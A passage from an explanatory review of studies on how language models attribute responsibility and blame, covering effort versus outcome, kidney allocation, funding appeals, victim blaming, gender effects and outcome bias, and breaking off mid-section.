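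Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups receive less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results don't fully fit that pattern. Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups, while White men and Black men both received mainly external ones. The models often explained failures internally when the person was Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean, though several of those groups are hardly marginalised. Changing a person's name and nationality should not change the explanation for why they failed an exam. The models' explanations did change, but not always to the detriment of marginalised groups. Just-world belief alone would not predict such differences, because it applies to everyone.

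By any other standard, it is hard to say whether the explanations were right. A single sentence is rarely enough to tell why someone succeeded, and no people answered the same prompts for comparison. Some of the descriptions also point to a cause. For example, a person who forgot to submit an essay on time probably did not fail because the task was difficult. The measure d is also limited because it adds effort and ability together. A model that explains failure by low ability gives an internal explanation but, in Weiner's terms, does not hold the person responsible, because people do not choose to lack ability.

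### Rewarding effort or results

Separating effort from ability requires a task in which both are known. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, the most force that person could exert, and an effort, the percentage of that strength used. A contestant's force is strength multiplied by effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

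Suppose the box weighs 7 and the contestants are as follows.

| | Strength | Effort | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant A | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Contestant B | 10 | 30% | 3 |

A and B lifted with equal force, but their combined force was only 6, so they failed. A was close to the limit, while B was barely trying. B could have saved the attempt by raising effort to 40%, whereas A would have needed 100%. People blame B more in cases like this, but GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 blamed the two about equally.

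When a strong and a weak contestant both used half their strength, people gave them similar credit or blame. The models gave the stronger one more credit when the pair succeeded and the weaker one more blame when they failed. Across 55 cases, a rule based on force alone predicted GPT-4's judgments well, with correlations of 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. The rule that best predicted people's judgments combined how hard each contestant tried with how easily either could have changed the result, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes.

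The first experiment asked about responsibility, and the second asked how large a bonus each contestant should receive. The bonuses people gave followed effort almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes, whereas those the models gave again followed force.

*Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, extended the responsibility test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. All ten judged success in ways fairly close to people's, and most of the disagreement was about failure. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Qwen model even tended to give more blame to contestants who had lifted more. Larger models' judgments were closer to people's, but force still best explained most models' answers. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well match people more closely.

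Both ways of judging can be defended. Many employers pay for output, and a partner who contributes more has some claim to a larger share. But the two ways rest on different ideas of what makes a reward deserved. Under the models' rule, a weak person who tries as hard as possible can get more blame than a strong person who makes little effort. The rule therefore penalises people for something they cannot control, which human observers in Weiner's account try to avoid.

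### One kidney, two patients

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) is the fullest test of whether models act on their judgments of responsibility. It adapts an earlier study of people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, and tests 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Gemma and Llama families. Seven of the models were tested both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 19 configurations.

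In every story, Patients A and B need the same kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. They are alike except that B has a habit that can damage the kidneys: smoking, heavy drinking, drug abuse or a poor diet.

In the first part, the doctors have already given A the kidney because of B's habit. The model rates whether B is responsible for three things, from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes").

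| Patient B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not receiving the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The 19 configurations averaged 4.43 on responsibility for the habit, almost exactly the human figure. Models with reasoning also matched people on the other two questions. When B had given up the habit after the diagnosis, the models rated B 0.89 points less responsible for missing out on the kidney, and people rated B 0.79 points less responsible. Ratings of responsibility for the habit itself hardly changed.

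In the second part, the model must give the kidney to A, give it to B or choose between them at random. B has now given up the habit, is unlikely to relapse and has the same medical prospects as A, so the only difference between them is B's past. Most people (67.6%) chose A, and only 3.2% chose B. Models with reasoning chose A 9.4% of the time, and models without it did so 24.7% of the time. Across all configurations, the models left the decision to chance in 82.6% of cases.

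The models' ratings also provided a consistent reason for this. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average rating of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide based on B's habit. People averaged 3.9, close to the neutral point of 4.

### What the patients knew

The second part also varied what the patients had known about the danger. In one version both knew the risk, in another they did not know but could easily have found out, and in a third they could not easily have found out. The table compares the models' answers in the first and third versions with people's average over all three, again on the seven-point scale.

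| Statement | Models, patients knew | Models, no access to the information | People, average | Largest change in people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by B's habit would be unfair | 5.30 | 6.21 | 3.90 | 0.14 |
| B is responsible for the habit | 6.38 | 3.87 | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| Missing out on the kidney is B's own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 4.84 | 0.61 |

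What B knew hardly affected people's answers but strongly affected the models' answers, in keeping with the principle in medical ethics that a choice counts fully only when it is informed. Being able to find out counted almost as much as knowing. The researchers also tried versions in which a person or an AI had wrongly told the patients that the habit was safe. The models treated this much like having no access to the information, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

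The difference between models and people is clearest in the version where the patients knew. The models held B at least as responsible for the habit as people did, and about as responsible for the kidney failure, but did not blame B as much for losing the kidney. They gave A the kidney in only 24.2% of cases, and in 7.5% when the patients had no access to the information. For models without reasoning, the article's main text reports a drop from 37.4% to 12.6%, while its appendix reports one from 30.6% to 10.3%.

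### Exceptions and the effect of reasoning

Llama 4 Scout chose A almost every time and never chose randomly, which makes it harsher than people. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about a fifth of cases, a choice very few people made.

In the seven models that ran in both modes, turning reasoning on raised ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure by 0.36 points on the five-point scale and for missing out on the kidney by 0.56. It also raised the share of random decisions from 81.5% to 88.0%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judgment and action. The evidence about action is limited because two models account for most of the change in decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from choosing A 32.8% of the time to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five rarely chose A in either mode, so they had little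 room to change.

The researchers then looked at the written reasoning of five models. In 279 cases, a model rated B as highly responsible and still chose randomly. In 97% of these, the text acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. A keyword search did most of this sorting, and the two GPT models provided explanations written for the reader instead of their hidden reasoning. The texts at least show that the models had not overlooked B's past.

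Several checks suggest that the preference for chance is real but partly depends on the set-up:

- Renaming the random option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made little difference in the models that the researchers rechecked. They chose it 73.5% and 77.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% under the original name.
- In the main experiment, each model answered about many patients in one long conversation. When each question came in a separate conversation, random decisions fell from 83% to 64%.
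- With a lung cancer treatment instead of a kidney, the results were similar. With hip surgery, where smoking makes complications more likely, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning switched from always choosing randomly to choosing A in 85% of cases.

Models seem reluctant to choose between patients only when the patients differ solely in their past conduct. Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier kidney study in which models rarely chose to flip a coin when the patients differed in age, general health or number of dependants.

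### When models do give less to the blameworthy

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that models rationed help by how much people seemed to deserve it when the help was money. Fourteen models divided $10,000 among appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and varied how each person came to need the money.

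One set of appeals comes from someone who lost the use of a car, then lost income, and is now behind on rent. In one version, an accident damaged the car. In another, the engine failed after the owner put off getting it checked. In a third, the person was charged with drink-driving after a crash, and a fourth adds that they have taken responsibility and started counselling.

On average, people whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it. People whose own choices had caused their need received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Adding a step towards recovery increased the amount by $795. An equal share among five people would be $2,000, so these differences are large.

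The typical model split the money equally every time when appeals differed only in names that suggested race, but only 3% of the time when they differed in the cause of the need. The developers' efforts to prevent discrimination may have taught models to disregard race and gender, but not whether people are to blame for their need.

Why would models penalise careless car owners but not smokers? The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter:

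- Money is divisible, so a model can give less to one person without giving nothing. A kidney is not.
- In the kidney stories, the doctor confirms that B has the same prospects as A. Nothing reassures the model that a person who still drinks will use the money well, so a lower share may reflect a forecast instead of a penalty. The bonus for recovery fits that reading.
- Lukk's models replied with numbers alone and had their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. However, most of the kidney models chose randomly even without reasoning.

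The prompt's wording also affects the size of the gap between hardship from outside causes and hardship from the person's own choices. On a subset of the appeals, the typical model's gap was $165 when the prompt mentioned only "funding priority", $280 when the model was asked who would benefit most, and $381 when it was asked who was most deserving. The $280 gap is a little surprising, since eviction is no easier for someone who neglected a car.

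The study did not ask people to divide the same $10,000, so its results don't show whether models are harsher or kinder than people. Lukk instead compared the models with surveys of attitudes to welfare, in which the public tends to favour claimants who did not cause their own hardship. The models followed that pattern, but Lukk states that matching public attitudes does not make a model fair, and warns against models that punish people for stigmatised problems.

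### Is ignoring desert a bias or a principle?

The disagreement over the kidney is partly about justice, and philosophers have not settled it. On a desert-based view, responsibility should affect who bears an unavoidable burden. The best argument for this view is fairness to Patient A. If A avoided smoking and B did not, a coin toss gives A half the risk of dying, even though B's choices, and not A's, made the shortage worse. A person can find that unfair without thinking that B deserves to die.

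Some egalitarians accept part of this argument. G. A. Cohen held that justice should remove disadvantages for which people are not responsible, which allows chosen risks to be treated differently. Other egalitarians would give both patients an equal chance. Hosseini and colleagues connect the models' answers to this view, and to the work of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Defenders of equal chances can point out that both patients need the kidney equally and that death is far too harsh a penalty for smoking. Addiction and poverty also limit how freely people choose their habits, and a doctor who judges those habits will notice some vices more readily than others.

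In practice, desert is also hard to observe. In the kidney stories, readers are told only that smoking can sometimes lead to kidney failure, not that it caused B's. The same problem arises with success. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) points out that many experiments on fair pay use obvious luck, such as a coin toss. In its own set-up, an observer who divides two workers' earnings has to infer how likely it is that the winner performed better. Someone could accept the desert-based view in principle but refuse to apply it when the evidence is this weak.

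Most people's preference for A therefore does not make the models wrong. Nearly a third of the human participants did not choose A either, and people's average answer on unfairness was close to neutral. The original study's participants were also mainly from Western countries, and views about what people deserve vary between cultures.

A more useful standard is whether models apply their principle consistently. In the kidney study they mostly do, since they call it unfair to decide by past conduct and then decline to do so. But the models chose A about three times as often when the patients had known the risk. A strict commitment to equal chances would not produce that difference, so at least some configurations were weighing responsibility.

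Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in both experiments without a reasoning mode. It always chose randomly between a smoker and a non-smoker who needed a kidney, yet it gave noticeably less money to people it could blame for their need. The largest of Lukk's models tended to favour blameless people most strongly, whereas the more capable models in the kidney study's reasoning test were the most likely to choose randomly. The models could be following a principle, such as that desert may affect how much money people get but not whether they live. Or they may have learned a rule about medical ethics and never extended it to rent. Asking the same models to allocate a divisible treatment and an indivisible grant would help distinguish these explanations.

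Other evidence also suggests that models are not consistent about fairness. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found in *Fair Like Us?* that models tend to prefer stricter fairness rules than people do, but also behave more selfishly and change their answers depending on how information is presented.

The kidney stories and the funding appeals do not show whether models hold a just-world belief, because both state what the person did. A model that gives less to a drunk driver is responding to a stated fact. An observer shows a just-world belief by inferring fault from the misfortune alone, when no such fact is available.

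## How models judge victims

A woman reading a message on her phone steps into the road against a red light, and a driver going slightly over the speed limit hits her. Her conduct helped cause the accident, so a model that assigns her part of the responsibility may be right. Assigning her more than her conduct warrants is victim blaming, but people disagree about how much that is.

A test can avoid this disagreement by changing something that has no bearing on what she did. Suppose she breaks a wrist in one version and dies in another, while the light, the phone and the car's speed stay the same. If a model holds her 30% responsible in the first version and 50% in the second, her conduct cannot explain the difference, so at least one of the answers is wrong, whatever the correct share is.

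The story has to state the car's speed, because otherwise a death suggests a faster car and gives the model a sensible reason to hold the driver more responsible. The test detects only inconsistency, so a model that held the pedestrian 90% responsible in both versions would pass, even if that figure were too harsh. Checking whether it is too harsh would take an outside standard, such as the shares of responsibility that courts usually assign.

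Responsibility ratings also do not capture derogation, the low opinion of a victim's character that Lerner and Simmons measured. A model could describe the pedestrian as careless and still rate her character favorably, so a test needs a separate question about her character.

In people, victim blaming is linked to just-world belief. *Role of just-world beliefs* (2025), by Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 363 and 1,143 participants. In the larger one, people who believed more strongly in a just world blamed victims more. It also mattered whether a second person, such as an offender, stood out in the story. In the smaller experiment, identifying details about the victim seemed to strengthen the link between belief and blame when no offender stood out and weaken it when one did, but the larger experiment did not reproduce this pattern.

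The research on models has looked only at their judgments of victims. No published study appears to have checked whether the models that agree most with just-world statements also blame victims most.

### Drivers who hit a tree

In the master's thesis *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Delft University of Technology), Oguz (2025) varied the severity of the injury while keeping the victim's conduct the same. In each of 144 short news reports, a driver who had been looking at a phone, speeding, or awake for 16 hours crashes into a tree and either dies or suffers a spinal cord injury. Oguz also varied the driver's age and gender, the city, and whether the trip was private or a food delivery.

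ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each responded to every report once, giving 288 sets of responses. Each set came from a single conversation. The model first suggested how to prevent similar crashes and who should act, then named whoever it considered most responsible, and finally rated how responsible six parts of the road system were, from government policy to the driver.

Oguz reports that the purpose of the trip affected how the models allocated responsibility far more than the severity of the crash or the driver's gender did. Severity made little difference overall, with a gap of 3.8 percentage points between fatal and non-fatal crashes. The gap between male and female drivers was 2.9 points.

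| Trip | Driver's behaviour | Model | Times the model held the company most responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Any | Both | 0 of 144 |
| Food delivery | Fatigue | Both | 48 of 48 |
| Food delivery | Speeding | Both | 41 of 48 |
| Food delivery | Using a phone | ChatGPT-4o | 1 of 24 |
| Food delivery | Using a phone, driver died | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 12 |
| Food delivery | Using a phone, driver survived | DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 12 |

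In all other cases, the models held the driver most responsible. (The thesis's discussion puts the last figure at 25%, but the totals add up only if it is 1 in 12.)

The last two rows show the only clear effect of severity. When the driver died, DeepSeek shifted responsibility from the driver to the company. Just-world reasoning predicts the opposite, because an observer who wants to see the world as fair should blame drivers more when they die. An observer who wants to feel in control of their own safety should also blame them more, an explanation that Oguz traces to a 1966 experiment by Walster. With only 12 crashes in each group, the pattern may not replicate, just as the subtler result in Twardawski and colleagues' first experiment did not.

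Oguz concludes that the models show not traditional victim blaming but what the thesis calls compliance-based attribution, meaning that their answers follow the way a question frames the problem. When the question was about prevention, 89.5% of their 2,561 suggestions concerned something other than the driver's own behaviour, such as road design or company policy. When the question was who was most responsible, they named the driver in 65% of cases.

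This contrast is weaker evidence of inconsistency than Oguz suggests, because the two questions can have different correct answers. A crash barrier might save a driver who is texting, even though its absence did not cause the texting. The second question also required a single answer, and a private crash involving one car has few possible answers.

The difference between private and work trips is also defensible. A company that lets someone work for 16 hours straight has considerable control over that person's fatigue, but less over whether they glance at a phone. The models' ratings were also less one-sided than their choice of a single culprit. The driver's rating made up 31% to 36% of the total for private trips and 18% to 20% for deliveries. Equal ratings for all six parts would have given the driver 17%.

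The thesis supports only the conclusion that these two models generally blamed drivers who died no more than drivers who survived with a serious injury. Every driver had done something dangerous, so the results don't show how the models would treat someone who had done nothing wrong. Asking about prevention first may also have made the later answers more favourable to the driver.

### Intimate images shared without consent

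Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is a deliberate act by an offender, and sexual offences have long been subject to false beliefs that researchers call rape myths. *Changes in Certitude, Adherence, and Attitude*, a study of mock jurors, lists four kinds: beliefs that blame the victim, excuse the offender, doubt the allegation, or hold that only certain groups of people experience rape. Only the first kind is victim blaming in the strict sense.

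Adair and Senn (2026) note in *The Role of Rape Myth Acceptance, Situational Context, and Gender* that people often blame the victims of image-based abuse. According to *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*, they blame victims for having taken the picture. The picture is a cause of the abuse because nobody could have shared it if it did not exist. But agreeing to send a picture to one person is not agreeing to its publication, so taking it does not make the victim responsible for what the recipient did.

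Peleg-Koriat and colleagues tested four models on such cases in *Reproduced by the Machine*, published in the *Journal of Interpersonal Violence* in May 2026. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, they used ten short stories that varied the length of the relationship, the survivor's role and how much of the survivor's body the image showed. Varying relationship length and exposure is useful because neither makes a victim more responsible for someone else's decision to share an image.

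All four models (Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet) identified the perpetrator as mainly to blame, but some of their responses still contained implicit bias. Grok 3's responses were the most consistent with rape myths, particularly as the stories became more complex, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's showed the least victim blaming. Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to respond to the stories with high exposure.

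Omnicuris ranks the models without giving rates, so the gap between Grok and Gemini could be large or small. A model can also agree with rape myths without blaming the victim, for instance by making excuses for the offender. The refusals also complicate scoring, because a model that declines the most sensitive stories gives no answers in the cases where bias may be most likely.

### Seeing victims as better people

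In 2021 the psychologists Jordan and Kouchaki described a "virtuous victim" effect, in which people see someone as more moral simply because another person has wronged them. They suggested that this effect helps restore justice by motivating people to help the victim and punish the offender. A concern for justice could therefore lead to the opposite of the derogation that Lerner described.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, adapted their stories for five models. In one, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. Liu combined these ratings into one score and averaged it over ten runs. Lucia does the same thing in both versions, so a consistent rater would give her the same score.

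| Rater | iPad returned | iPad broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 7.9 | 8.8 | +0.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 6.5 | 7.9 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.2 | 8.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.7 | 7.4 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 |
| People (earlier study) | not given | not given | +0.5 |

Every model rated Lucia more favorably when she was a victim, and the average increase was about twice as large as in humans. However, this result comes from a single story, and a classmate's carelessness may simply draw attention to Lucia's kindness in lending the iPad.

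A more serious story tested whether the effect depends on how the victim behaved beforehand. A woman meets a man at a party. In one version nothing happens, in another he assaults her, and in a third she first agrees to sex, then wants to stop, and he forces her to continue. People in the earlier study rated the woman 1.1 points higher when he assaulted her without any prior consent than when nothing happened. The increase was only 0.2 points when she had first agreed, although he assaulted her in that version too.

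Liu reports that the models did not penalise earlier consent in this way. But only the two ChatGPT models rated both versions of the assault, and both times they gave the woman 9.0, the highest possible score, so a small penalty might not have shown. ChatGPT 5 Instant also gave 9.0 to the woman to whom nothing happened, so a victim could not score higher.

The other three models gave no valid rating of the woman who had never consented, in up to 30 attempts. DeepSeek and Gemini rated the woman who had at first agreed. Liu suggests the refusals may mean that the models treat an assault without any prior consent as more harmful. Particular words in the prompt may instead have triggered the models' safety rules.

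Although the article is about judicial decisions, these results are ratings of the victims' character. Liu asked the models for prison sentences in a separate test, which varied the prestige of the defendant's job. The results therefore don't show whether rating a victim more highly would lead a model to punish the offender more severely. Liu also didn't ask how responsible the victims were, so a model could rate Lucia's character highly and still answer that she should have been more careful with her iPad.

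### When the person affected is a woman

The largest of these studies, *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the gender of the people in a conflict affects whom models blame. It used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the poster's gender and the other person's (male or female). Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

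| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Share of changes favouring women | Odds of blame, woman as poster | Odds of blame, woman as other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

The models were somewhat more lenient towards posters who were women. They were much more likely to blame posters of either gender when the other person was a woman. In one example, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will justify the rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was a man, but three blamed him when the partner was a woman.

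The multipliers in the last column make the effect on most verdicts look larger than it was. They apply to the odds of blame, which are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise GPT-5 mini's chance of blaming a particular poster from 1% to about 8.5%, or from 50% to about 90%. Most of the conflicts were clear cases in which the models excused the poster whatever the genders. Across all comparisons, changes that favoured women outnumbered changes that favoured men by only 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

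Some verdicts would have changed by chance if the models had judged the same post again, but those changes should favour men as often as women. Romantic conflicts raise a different problem, because changing one person's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one or the reverse. When Sharma and colleagues left out romantic and unclear relationships, making the other person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2. The effect therefore persists outside romance, but it is much smaller for the models that had shown it most strongly.

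Part of the difference between the two roles may come from how people write. Posters call themselves "I" and the other person "he" or "she", so a post reveals the poster's gender less often than the other person's.

The other person is not always a victim. For example, the man who refused to move did not obviously wrong his partner. But for 15% of the posts, the models also rated the other person on scales from 1 to 10, which comes closer to testing for victim blaming. When the other person was a woman, the models rated her 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict than a man who had done the same things. They also gave her higher ratings for harm suffered and for sympathy.

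The models therefore assign more responsibility to a man in that position for identical conduct. This inconsistency does not show whether they are too hard on men or too easy on women, but the forum's own verdicts offer a hint. In some posts, Llama blamed the poster only when the other person was a woman. Forum users had found the poster at fault in 44% of these, compared with 17% of the posts where Llama's verdict did not change. In many of the posts where it changed, then, the harsher verdict matched human opinion, and Llama may have given too little weight to harm to a man.

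### Why the results differ

The studies reach different results partly because their stories differ in who can be blamed. In one, a driver on a private trip hits a tree, and nobody else is involved. In another, someone's former partner publishes an intimate image of them. Twardawski and colleagues found that the presence of a second person affects how much people blame victims. A model could blame the driver in the first story and the former partner in the second without treating victims any differently.

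The form of the question also affects what a study finds. Asking who is most responsible produces one name, and a model can give the right name while saying something unfair about the victim in the next sentence. The responses about intimate images included both correct verdicts and implicit bias, so a study that recorded only whom the model blamed would have missed the bias. Free-text answers are harder to score, because someone has to decide whether a remark such as "be careful whom you trust with pictures" is advice or blame.

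Developers also have more reason to train models carefully on sexual violence than on car crashes. The refusals fit this explanation, because models refused to respond to some of the stories about assault and intimate images, but ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered every question about the crashes. Careful training on one subject may not carry over to another.

The studies don't show that newer models have improved on older ones. Each study used its own stories and mostly its own models, so the effect of a newer model is hard to separate from the effect of a different task. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from the first half of 2025 and responded to the same ten stories, yet they came out at opposite ends of the ranking. None of the studies included the leading models of late 2026. Testing those models on both the pedestrian accident and an image-abuse case, with mild and severe outcomes,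 would help separate the effects of model and task.

### Survivors, investigators and courts

A survivor who asks one of these models about an intimate image will probably read that the offender is to blame. The rest of the response could still do harm, as could getting no response. Tone also matters. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers abuse carried out through phones, online accounts and similar technology. In that study, 68 participants raised emotional concerns about models' answers, and survivors preferred encouraging replies to neutral or detached ones.

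*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) describes stigma, shame and fear of judgment as barriers to seeking help after violence by a partner, especially for men. If models judge the same events less harmful when they happen to a man, as the Reddit ratings suggest, they may also be less likely to recognize abuse when a man describes experiencing it. This inference comes from everyday disputes, and models may respond differently to violence.

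Both tendencies could harm investigations. Police in the United States can classify a rape report as "unfounded", meaning they concluded that no crime occurred. *Decoding Disbelief*, which analysed 5,638 narratives from rape reports, links the disproportionate use of this label to myths such as the belief that victims frequently lie. A model that summarises a report full of an officer's doubts could present those doubts as evidence. The virtuous victim effect could cause the opposite mistake. Liu's scores included trustworthiness, and in a disputed case an investigator should not trust one person's account more merely because the file calls that person the victim.

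Research led by Kirsten Rinde found that victim-blaming language in Norwegian trials can lead to shorter sentences for people convicted of rape, according to the British Psychological Society. A model that drafts or summarises court documents could add such language or help remove it.

It is less clear whether a model's own sympathies would affect a legal decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant swayed the judges, though it was legally irrelevant. GPT-4o was not swayed and followed precedent. But the study tested sympathy for a defendant, not a victim, and precedent gave the model a clear rule to apply. Sentencing often leaves more discretion, so a model's opinion of the victim might have more influence there.

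## Judging decisions by their outcomes

Researchers can also test how someone judges a decision by changing only how badly it turned out. Suppose two surgeons each have a patient with the same condition, which kills 20% of people within a year if nobody operates. The operation itself kills 2% of patients. Both surgeons know these figures, examine their patients equally carefully and recommend the operation. One patient recovers and the other dies.

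Both decisions were sound, because the surgeons had the same information and used it in the same way. An observer who calls only the second decision a mistake shows outcome bias, which is judging a decision by a result the decider could not have known. An observer who says the second surgeon should have seen the death coming shows hindsight bias, which is judging an event to have been more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Hindsight bias can lead to outcome bias, because an observer who thinks the danger was obvious may fault the surgeon for ignoring it. But an observer can also accept that the risk was only 2% and still think less of the surgeon whose patient died.

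Both biases resemble just-world reasoning, because the observer starts from a bad result and works back to a fault, but neither requires a belief that the world is fair. Someone who thinks that illness strikes at random can still conclude that the surgeon must have done something wrong. By contrast, an observer who wants to see the world as just has a reason to find fault with the patient who died. When people suffer the results of their own decisions, as Oguz's drivers did when they hit a tree, both kinds of reasoning should lead to harsher judgments after a worse result.

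### When an outcome counts as evidence

An observer who doesn't know exactly what a decider did can learn something about the decision from its outcome. Suppose surgeons skip an allergy check in 10% of operations. Without the check, 10% of patients die; with it, 2% die. In 1,000 operations, 900 patients get the check and 18 of them die, while 100 don't get it and 10 of them die. Of the 28 deaths, 10 followed a skipped check. An observer who learns only that a patient died should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the surgeon skipped the check from 10% to about 36%.

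If the records show that the surgeon did the check, the death adds no evidence about whether it was done. The death might still be evidence about the risk of the operation, but if the 2% figure came from 200 deaths in 10,000 operations, one more death raises it only to 2.01%. Even if the operation turned out to be far more dangerous than anyone thought, that would not make the earlier decision careless, because the surgeon could not have used that information.

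In people, much of the effect of outcomes on blame depends on inferences about carelessness. Nobes et al. (2023) found that observers considered people who caused accidental harm more negligent when the result was worse, and blamed them more for that reason. This could be hindsight bias or a reasonable revision of beliefs, depending on how much observers are told about the person's conduct. However, observers usually assigned high levels of punishment only when the person seemed negligent and the result was bad.

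Some philosophers would defend judging conduct more harshly when it causes more harm, even when the conduct is fully known. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made famous the problem of moral luck, which arises when something outside a person's control affects how much blame the person seems to deserve. Many legal systems, for example, punish murder more severely than an attempt that fails by chance. Higher ratings of deserved punishment after greater harm may therefore reflect a view about justice, but higher ratings of the original risk are harder to defend.

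### Does seeing purpose make outcomes matter more?

People who readily see purpose in events might also assume that someone who caused harm meant to do so. *Means to an end* (2025), a Northeastern University paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, tested this idea in two experiments with a total of 291 people.

In the first experiment, one group of students read about explanations by purpose and then wrote some of their own, such as why candles have wicks. A control group read an unrelated text. Both groups judged stories in which intention and result did not match. In one, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. In another, she thinks the powder is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Condemning the accidental poisoner or excusing the would-be one counted as judging by outcome. Some participants had two seconds for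 each answer, while others had to wait ten seconds before answering. Participants also judged nine unwarranted explanations by purpose, like those in Kelemen's studies.

The reading had the opposite of its intended effect. Students who read about purpose accepted 4.66 of the nine explanations on average, compared with 5.55 in the control group. The text described inappropriate uses of such explanations as well as appropriate ones, so it may have worked as a warning. Among students who had to wait, those who read it were also less likely to judge by outcome, but it made no significant difference for hurried students.

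These results fit the idea that teleological thinking makes outcomes matter more, but the reading could also have produced them simply by making students more careful. Two other findings count against the idea. The reading did not change how well students recognised what the characters intended, and students who accepted more purpose-based explanations did not judge by outcome more often.

The second experiment, with 134 adults and no time pressure, replaced the reading with a change in task order. Judging purpose-based explanations first had no effect on the moral judgments that followed. Only one of the four correlations between accepting these explanations and moral judgments was statistically significant. People who accepted more of the explanations considered accidental harm less acceptable (r = −0.25), which accounts for about 6% of the variation in those judgments. The correlations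 for deserved punishment and failed attempts to cause harm were not significant.

The researchers excluded 132 of their 423 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. They conclude that teleological thinking probably does not strongly influence judgments by outcome. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that a model that favours explanations by purpose will also judge decisions by their results, though nobody appears to have tested this in models.

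### Larger effects in the models of 2023

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed comparison between people and language models. It repeated eight studies on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Two of the studies, which Kneer and Skoczeń had first run with people, concerned risky acts that either ended badly or did no harm. In a typical case of this kind, two drivers are equally drunk, but one hits a pedestrian and the other gets home safely.

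In one study, each participant learned of only one outcome. The models first estimated how likely harm was. They then learned what had happened and rated how likely harm had been, how far the person should have expected it, and how reckless, negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment the person was. The ratings should be consistent across the two versions, since the person did the same thing in both.

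Almeida and colleagues report the effect of the outcome as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. The largest effect in people was 0.83. In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, the effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, even though each model could have repeated its earlier estimate, which was still in the conversation. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable responses out of 100, and the outcome significantly affected only its two ratings of how likely or foreseeable the harm was.

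These figures exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a model's answers to the same question vary less than different people's answers, and a smaller spread makes d larger. The average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so the same difference in ratings would produce a d nearly twice as large in the models. The smaller spread could account for the models' smallest effects but probably not for their largest.

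In the other study, participants saw both outcomes before giving any ratings, which made it obvious that the person had acted the same way in both cases. In people, this left the outcome with only a small effect on every rating except blame and punishment. The table shows the effects for Claude 2.1.

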